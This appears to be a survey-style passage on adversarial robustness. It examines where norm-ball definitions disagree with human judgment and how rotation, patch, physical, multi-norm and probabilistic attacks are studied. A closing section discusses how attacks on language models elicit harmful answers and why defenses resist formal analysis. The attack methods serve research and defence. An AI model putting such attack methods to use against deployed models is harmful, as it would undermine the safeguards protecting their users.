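Between 2017 and 2024, the record CIFAR-10 networks gained about 6 points of clean accuracy and 31 points of robust accuracy. Much of the early loss of accuracy must therefore have come from small training sets, overfitting and inefficient training. No one knows whether any of the remaining loss is inherent. Prach and Lampert's point about human vision suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust, but Tsipras and colleagues note that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore.

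Training the same network on the same generated images, with and without adversarial training, would measure the remaining loss of accuracy more cleanly. Bunzel could not make this comparison for the record CIFAR-10 network because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

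## Where the norm ball disagrees with human judgment

The standard definition of robustness is appropriate only if people would give every image in the norm ball the same label as the original. Researchers usually defend the ball by assuming that images a small distance apart look alike. Experiments with human viewers have found exceptions to both assumptions.

### Digits that change inside the ball

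An ordinary adversarial example makes a classifier wrongly change its answer when people still see the same class. An invariance-based adversarial example causes the opposite error, in which the classifier keeps its answer even though people now see a different class.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A digit classifier first rounds its input, setting every pixel above 0.5 to 1 and every other pixel to 0. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes nearly all changes smaller than 0.5 and makes the classifier very robust under ℓ∞. But an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can draw new strokes at a brightness of 0.4 and fade old ones to 0.6. A person may now see a 4 where there used to be a 1, but the two images are identical after rounding, so the classifier gives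 them the same label.

To test trained networks, the researchers needed small perturbations that change the digit for people. They built them without using any classifier:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, which should not change the digit they show.
3. Choose a transformed image that is close to the test image.
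4. Under an ℓ∞ limit, move every pixel of the test image toward the chosen image by up to ε.
5. Under ℓ0, group the pixels that differ most into clusters and copy only some of the clusters. A generative model picks the combination that looks most like the new digit.

The ℓ0 version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people the resulting images, mixed with unmodified digits. They then measured how often two networks, one with ordinary training and one with PGD training at ε = 0.3, agreed with people on the images where people saw a new digit.

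| Perturbation | People saw a new digit | Ordinary network agreed with people | PGD-trained network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand. People saw a new digit in 26% of the edited images at a budget of 0.3, and in 88% at 0.4. The jump makes sense because at 0.3 a new stroke is much fainter than a faded old one (0.3 against 0.7), while at 0.4 the two are closer in brightness (0.4 against 0.6).

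The first column may be somewhat too high. Tramèr and colleagues say they counted an image only if at least 70% of viewers agreed on the new digit. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48% for ℓ0 and 14% for ℓ∞ at that threshold in the text of the earlier paper, but their table also lists 55% and 21%.

The comparison between networks is also less certain. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, so it did no better than the robust ones. The later paper supports its claim with networks trained at different budgets. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits.

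### Why a certified network can be wrong

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, they matched 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

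The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the digit has changed and that label is wrong. If the hand-edited images are typical, 88% of test images have a different digit somewhere in the ball. The network provably keeps the original label throughout the ball for 87% of test images. At least 75% must therefore be in both groups, and for each of these, the network provably mislabels some image in the ball by human standards.

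Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can learn to be this robust and still do well on ordinary test images. It can use features that are more robust than the true label. Suppose the label is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the label in general, but in the collected data the two signs match 99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can reverse the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label, but cannot reverse the sign of the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% robust accuracy by the standard definition, yet it is wrong whenever the attacker changes the label.

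One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 and hardly changes under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4. But an image with many bright pixels need not show an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still agreed with them less often than an ordinary network did.

A budget of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same gray. Labels that change at 0.4 may not change at the budgets used for photographs.

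### Photographs that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such changes on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the unmodified versions.

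The people correctly classified roughly 64% of the perturbed images, and GPT-4 about 44%. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did even under attack, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the researchers' scaling laws predict for networks.

A perturbed image counted as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, AutoAttack changed a picture of a horse so much that people no longer labeled it "horse".

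The assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the label seems to fail for around 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. The true share could be higher, because AutoAttack is designed to fool a network, not to change what people see. It could also be lower, because some of these tiny photographs are hard to recognize even before an attack. The raters were only about 85% to 89% accurate on the unmodified versions, so their errors on those images account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points by which the estimate falls short of 100%. The sample was also very small, with three raters, all from the team that ran the study.

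The 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness either, because AutoAttack used the network's gradients. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often, but nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system.

### Small norms and similar appearance

A change that few people would notice can lie far outside the norm ball. If a white 32 × 32 image contains a full-height black vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 192 color values by their full range. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of √192, or about 13.9. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

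Two images can look alike without being close in norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared two CIFAR-sized photographs, of a dog and a horse, with slightly rotated and shifted copies. In each pair, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83.

Sharif and colleagues then tested the converse, whether images that are close in norm always look alike. They recruited 399 people online and divided them into groups. Some groups saw unmodified images, some saw images perturbed to fool only a network, and others saw images perturbed by about the same amount to mislead people as well. The table shows the share of images that people classified correctly.

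| Images and size of change | Unmodified | Made to fool a network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a team member edited each image by hand. For the photographs, a program steered the attack toward images with low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. SSIM compares patterns of brightness and contrast, and its scores correlate fairly well with people's judgments of image quality.

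The two CIFAR-10 budgets are much larger than those in common use today. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about 25/255, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench budget of 0.5. The study shows that a norm limit alone does not guarantee a similar appearance, but not that people would be misled at the standard budgets.

Some norms separate classes better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on adversarial examples, shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2 and 19.9 apart in ℓ1. Suppose we randomly raise or lower every pixel of the 7 by 0.3, keeping values between 0 and 1. About half the pixels stay the same, because most are already black or white and can move in only one direction. The digit stays readable because its strokes remain much brighter than the background, but the noisy copy is about 6 from the original in ℓ2 and about 120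 in ℓ1. By both measures, the 9 is closer to the 7 than the noisy copy is. Under ℓ∞ the noisy copy is closer, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9, which matches human judgment. Goodfellow gives this as a reason to prefer ℓ∞.

No ℓ2 budget works well for this 7. A ball large enough to contain the noisy copy also contains the 9, so a classifier that is robust there must label the 9 as a 7. If the ball is small enough to exclude the 9, it also excludes the noisy copy, and a classifier that is robust in it can still misclassify the copy. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, an image could be classified perfectly by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

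SSIM has both weaknesses of norms. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, swapping one actor's face for another's in a portrait gives a score of 0.95 out of 1, higher than the 0.87 for a noisy copy of the original. The horse and its slightly rotated version score only 0.36.

### Perturbations that sway people

People may also be somewhat sensitive to the patterns that fool networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They computed perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image as the eye does away from the center of gaze. The ℓ∞ size was 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget.

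Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns to interrupt visual processing. The viewer then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some images had the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation adds as much visual clutter but no longer lines up with the picture.

People made more mistakes with the real perturbation. Some viewers took more than one of the three tests (pets, vegetables, and spiders against snakes), giving 91 sets of results. Accuracy was lower with the perturbation than without it in 69 of the 91, and lower than with the upside-down version in 61. If turning the perturbation upside down made no difference, we would expect about 45 instead of 61.

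In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, the researchers perturbed an image of an airplane toward "dog", and viewers had to call it either a cat or a dog. They chose the perturbation's target label significantly more than half the time, so the perturbation must carry some information about the target class that people can use.

The effect on people is far weaker than on networks. The same perturbations reduced the accuracy of the ten networks to almost zero, but people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, reports that subtle perturbations can influence people too, even though a viewer might dismiss them as a flaw in the image.

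Studies of whether people can guess a network's wrong answer have reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people reliably agreed with networks about many kinds of images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that this agreement was weak and depended on the choice of images and labels. When its experiments controlled for these, agreement fell almost to chance. People can also guess the network's label without seeing what it describes. For example, someone choosing between two labels for a patch of static may go by its color.

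### Do robust networks see as people do?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks agree with people about unfamiliar images, as they should if adversarial training taught them to see as people do. The four ImageNet networks tested (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) were trained at 4/255 and have robust accuracies from 42% to 62%.

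The researchers looked for images on which two of the networks confidently disagree. They used an image generator trained on ImageNet and adjusted its inputs to minimize

−ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B),

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first network gives to class A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the second gives to class B. The total is close to zero only when the first network is nearly certain of A and the second is nearly certain of B. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Sixty people then chose between A and B for a share of the 1,008 resulting images, with ten people judging each image.

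Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. By comparison, the majority vote of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten viewers gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only about half the time.

The average is 50% by design, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers and every human choice therefore agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could still have found one network well ahead of the others. In the researchers' simulations, a network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86%, and none of the networks came close to that.

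Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide the stronger evidence. Their outputs matched individual viewers' judgments 67.3% of the time on average, while viewers agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, neither higher robust accuracy nor larger size was associated with significantly better agreement.

Adversarial training may still bring networks closer to human judgment than ordinary training does. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with similar images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Their own study included no ordinary networks. They also stress that their images need not lie in the norm ball around any photograph, so a network can disagree with people about these images without contradicting the claim that it is robust.

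### The dimensionality hypothesis

Salvatore and colleagues compare networks with people by measuring the set of images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%.

They measure the size of the set mainly with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the sampled images along perpendicular directions, the ratio is

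(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. The researchers' often-quoted figure of 20 dimensions for natural images comes from a different method, based on distances between neighboring images. That method gives at least 500 for the network, so the gap is large on either measure.

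Their hypothesis is that this excess causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. They illustrate this by replacing the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position among images of D values. The directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contribute

(D − d)/6

to the average squared distance from a random image. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072 this is 509 when d is 20, but only 2 when d is 3,060. A second term depends on the size of the ellipsoid, and in simulations the total fell from about 500 to about 50. That is still a long way for an attacker, since an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared ℓ2 distance of only about 3.

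As predicted, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from random images. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Their sampled images mostly looked like noise, but for a few classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer, dog and horse, people could recognize the animal. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

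These correlations support the hypothesis less than they may appear to. When a network is easy to fool, the search moves only a short distance before the network's confidence passes 90%, so the sampled image is almost the same as the random noise it started from. Random noise varies equally in all directions. A short distance therefore produces a high participation ratio automatically, and the two measurements are not independent.

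The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more on test images, but robust ones typically give it only 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore selects unusually extreme images for a robust network, which might make its sets look smaller.

Adversarial training could also cause both the robustness and the smaller sets. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have lower-dimensional sets, so testing the causal claim would require training networks that way and seeing whether they become more robust.

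### The case for keeping the norm ball

Robustness in a norm ball is best defended as a necessary but not sufficient condition for matching human judgment. If people see the same object throughout the ball, a classifier that changes its answer there is wrong by human standards on some of those inputs.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2,629 perturbed images fooled the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and 1,902 of them were still valid images of their original class. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for only part of the gap between networks and people.

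The norm ball also lets researchers measure robustness without new human labels, whereas studies of invariance-based examples need a panel of people for every new set of images. Even Jacobsen and colleagues, who criticize the norm ball, call norm-bounded robustness "a useful benchmark task".

Tramèr and colleagues object that even small perturbation budgets do harm, because their MNIST networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. But the altered digits in that test differed from the originals by 0.3 or 0.4. Robustness at 0.1 doesn't require a network to ignore changes that large, so the harm comes from how the networks learned, not from the epsilon-ball definition.

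A different budget for each image would avoid many of the changed labels, but Sharif and colleagues point out that setting those budgets might require human feedback on every image. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark instead. But their list comes from attacks on a single network. An attack on another network would produce different perturbations, which people would also have to check.

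## Attacks and inputs that a norm ball does not cover

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers have to start from a given image and change it only slightly. They sort attackers by what they may submit to the classifier and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
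|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and security guards |
| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam that delivers an advertisement |
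| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

People who watch an illegal stream don't mind a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, so the pirate has no reason to hide changes to the video. A less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't produce one can still use a more noticeable one.

Many papers justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway.

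An attacker can submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training can make this easier because it usually lowers clean accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD training reduces the average number of images an attacker needs from about 21 to about 8.

Whether robust training reduces total errors depends on how common attacks are. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 43.5 points. The robust network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 19% of its inputs. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, adds that the kind of error matters as well as the frequency of attacks, because errors that are easy to find and repeat are more useful to an attacker.

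### The case for a toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM treated norm-bounded perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other kinds of attack. They argue that solutions have not carried over, because the best defenses simply optimize robustness in the norm ball.

Two attacks that were not confined to a norm ball caused errors in the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at ε = 0.3. One left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background freely, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The other drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

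Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that well-defined toy problems let researchers measure progress and compare methods, and that researchers who can't solve them have little hope of solving vaguer ones. The toy problem of robustness within a norm ball is still unsolved, since the best reported CIFAR-10 network withstands AutoAttack on only about 75% of images.

These two positions are compatible. The realism objection is strong against a paper that claims to secure a real system through norm-ball robustness, but much weaker against one that uses the ball to study how networks fail.

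### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, replaced the norm ball with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. An angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift define each change. Only the inner problem of the min-max objective changes, and it now searches for the three values that produce the highest loss.

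An attacker can search a grid of rotations and shifts because only three numbers define each combination: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image. This lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

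Gradient attacks were much weaker than the grid search. The loss as a function of the angle and shifts has many low local maxima where a gradient search gets stuck, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found local maxima of similar height in the ℓ∞ ball. PGD is therefore a poor test of robustness to rotations, even though the gradients it needs can be computed.

Running the full grid for every training image would take too long. Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. This solves the inner problem only roughly, because if 5% of the allowed transformations fool the network, ten draws include at least one of them only about 40% of the time.

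They also had networks classify several randomly transformed copies of an input and return the most common answer. Their best ImageNet network reached 56% accuracy against the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a network trained on random rotations and shifts. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations did not make networks robust to rotations, and combining the two kinds of attack caused more errors than either alone.

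### Patches, physical objects and inputs made from scratch

An attacker can use a sticker to change a small part of an image by any amount. The allowed set, which replaces the norm ball, contains every image that differs from the original only inside a patch of a given size. For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 1 and withstands any ℓ∞ change below 0.286. A patch over the first two pixels can set them to 0 and 1, which lowers the score to −0.8.

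The min-max objective still applies to patches. If the position is fixed, PGD needs only a different projection, which restores the pixels outside the patch and clips those inside it to [0, 1]. The position is harder to optimize because it moves in whole pixels. A 50 × 50-pixel patch has 30,625 possible positions on a 224 × 224 image, so training can try only a few of them.

An attacker who alters a physical object controls its shape or surface but not the pixels that reach the classifier, which also depend on the lighting and the camera's angle and distance. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) says that researchers thought realistic transformations would make attacks harmless, until others designed attacks to withstand them.

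An attacker can do this with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also works against randomized defenses. The inner problem becomes

maximize over allowed appearances a: E[ L(θ, t(a), y) ],

where t is a random view of the object and E is the average over views. A pattern that gives a loss of 5 from one angle and 0.1 from nine others averages only 0.59, so the attacker does better with one that gives 1 from every angle. Adversarial training against such an attacker is possible in principle, but it requires a model of how each object looks from each view.

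The appearances an attacker can use depend on the application. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an attack that fools face recognition with specially made glasses. They argue that at a checkpoint with guards, an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise because it would also fool the guards. The allowed set would then be every disguise that a guard would accept as a face.

Unrestricted adversarial examples have no original image. Spammers, for example, compose pictures from scratch to avoid detection. Gilmer and colleagues also collected cases of people fooling a phone app that recognizes hot dogs, using such things as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

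We can still write a min-max objective for these attacks by letting the attacker choose any image that people would give a particular label. But searching this set requires a program that can tell which images belong to it, and such a program would already be a perfect classifier. A generative model can supply candidate images, but training then covers only the images that the model can produce.

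### Several norms at once

Even among norm balls, robustness in one may not carry over to another. Maini and colleagues used CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and none of these three balls contains another. For example, the ℓ1 attacker can change 12 values from 0 to 1, and each change is 33 times the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values by 0.03, which adds up to an ℓ1 size of about 92.

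Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. They use the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones (10,000 in the earlier example). The ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 reverses the averages of the weak features, as before, while an ℓ1 budget of 2 reverses the strong feature.

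After the ℓ∞ attack, the weak features of a positive example average −0.03, and its strong feature is +1 in 95% of cases. After the ℓ1 attack, exactly the same is true of a negative example. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so any classifier's accuracies on them add up to at most 100%. The same argument works with the classes swapped, so average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%. A classifier can reach 50% by always giving the same answer.

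Training for robustness to several norms replaces the single ball in the min-max objective with the union of the balls for each norm and leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions of the inner step, both of which run a separate attack for each norm. "Max" trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, while "Avg" trains on all of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained and tested on a single kind of attack.

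Maini and colleagues combined the norms inside the attack with multi steepest descent (MSD). At each iteration, MSD takes one step for each norm from the current perturbation and projects each result onto that norm's ball. It then continues from the candidate with the highest loss, so a single search can switch between norms. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on 1,000 test images. An image counts in the last column only if the network withstood every attack in all three norms.

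| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations was not robust even to those. It resisted the gradient attack used in training reasonably well, but gradient-free attacks defeated it. Tramèr and Boneh had a similar problem on MNIST, where a network trained against all three norms appeared robust until gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. MSD reached 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for "max" in the same study.

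If each separate attack found the true maximum, "max" would solve the inner problem exactly, so the advantage of MSD must come from a better search rather than a better objective.

Attackers can also mix perturbations, for example by spending half of an ℓ∞ budget and half of an ℓ1 budget on the same image. This doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the mixture lowers the score by the average of the two full attacks' reductions, which is never more than the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh found that CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly, but that mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations produced a stronger attack.

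Robustness to several norms remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network that chooses among specialized subnetworks for each input. Its accuracy against all three norms was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84%. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best results yet for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. These budgets differ from those Maini and colleagues used, so the results do not directly measure progress since 2020.

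### From every perturbation to nearly every perturbation

The standard definition rejects a classifier for a single error in the ball, however rare. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, allow errors in a small share ρ of it. A classifier is robust at x with tolerance ρ if

P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ≤ ρ, with δ drawn at random from the ball.

In the one-pixel example from the section on PGD, the classifier errs on 6% of the allowed range, so it is robust at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05.

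Robey and colleagues train on the average of the highest fraction ρ of losses in the ball, rather than on the single highest loss. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk. Suppose ten random perturbations give eight losses of 0.1, one of 0.8 and one of 1.2. With ρ = 0.2, the training loss is the average of the highest two, 1.0, whereas the average of all ten is 0.28 and the maximum is 1.2. The method estimates this average from random samples and needs no gradient search for the worst perturbation. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

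| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust with tolerance 0.01 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic method keeps nearly all the clean accuracy and does best against random perturbations, but it gives no protection against PGD. Both results arise because random noise changes a score very little in high dimensions. For images of CIFAR-10's size, a linear classifier is robust with tolerance 0.01 in an ℓ2 ball if its robust radius exceeds about 4% of ε. Meeting this requirement reduces accuracy only slightly, but if a classifier barely meets it, an attacker who follows the gradient can change the prediction with a perturbation of about 4% of ε.

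Probabilistic robustness tolerates errors in a small fraction of the ball, and an attacker can find them even without gradients. If 1% of the ball is misclassified, 100 independent random tries have a 63% chance of finding at least one error. Probabilistic robustness is therefore better suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, than to attackers who can try repeatedly.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir make training examples with a noisy gradient search that raises the loss while pulling the image back toward the original. They measure the share of random perturbations that a network withstands. For an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and noise of scale 0.2, this share was 80.62%, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 32.53%, down from 45.80% with PGD training, and clean accuracy was almost the same. The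 measure seems to leave out images that the network already gets wrong, since some of its values are well above clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to giving less weight to examples with very high losses. But at their settings, an example with a loss of 10 has only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. Removing the weights lowered the measure by 3.14 points for a large CIFAR-100 network and left it almost unchanged for a smaller one. Variation between training runs could explain much of that difference.

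### What carries over to language models

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text changes only by whole words or characters. The gradient still gives a direction that would raise the loss, but a small step in that direction usually produces numbers that do not represent any word. According to Rando and colleagues, this makes gradient-based attacks much less effective on text, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches do.

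No norm captures whether two texts mean the same thing. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing every word.

The standard definition can still work for a text classifier. Each film review, for instance, has a correct label, and a list of acceptable substitutes for each word gives the attacker a finite set of changes. The min-max objective then applies, although the attacker has to choose among words instead of following a gradient.

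This framework is harder to apply to a language model that writes free text. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the request, so researchers have no reason to keep the attacker close to a particular request, as they would with an image, and they usually allow any input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacks on an image classifier trivial.

There is also no single correct way to label an answer as harmful or harmless. Developers and users may disagree about the label, and even people have trouble judging whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Without an agreed label, an attack has no exact loss to maximize, so researchers use substitutes such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help.

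The idea of training on the worst inputs one can find also applies to language models, which developers train on attacks that have already succeeded. Some researchers perturb a model's internal values instead of its input text. This makes small gradient steps possible again, but the perturbed values need not correspond to any text. Rando and colleagues conclude that no existing defense allows a formal analysis of its security.

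They argue that it is hard to define or test what a language model must never produce, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. This is their answer to the suggestion that language models might be easier to protect because they only have to avoid certain outputs and need not give the right answer in every context. They also distinguish average-case from worst-case progress. Newer models are generally harder to attack, but most still produce harmful answers under some attack.

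Researchers could define a toy problem for text by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words. With 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions, far too many to check one by one. Rando and colleagues note that the field has mostly avoided such limits in order to study realistic attackers.

### Classifying attackers without a norm

Standards bodies need terms that cover all these cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. Its taxonomy classifies attacks by type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which use AI models to carry out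 tasks.

In these terms, a white-box PGD attack on an image classifier is an evasion attack by someone who knows the weights and can alter the input after training. The norm and ε specify only how much the attacker can alter the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign may have the same goal and knowledge but a different capability.
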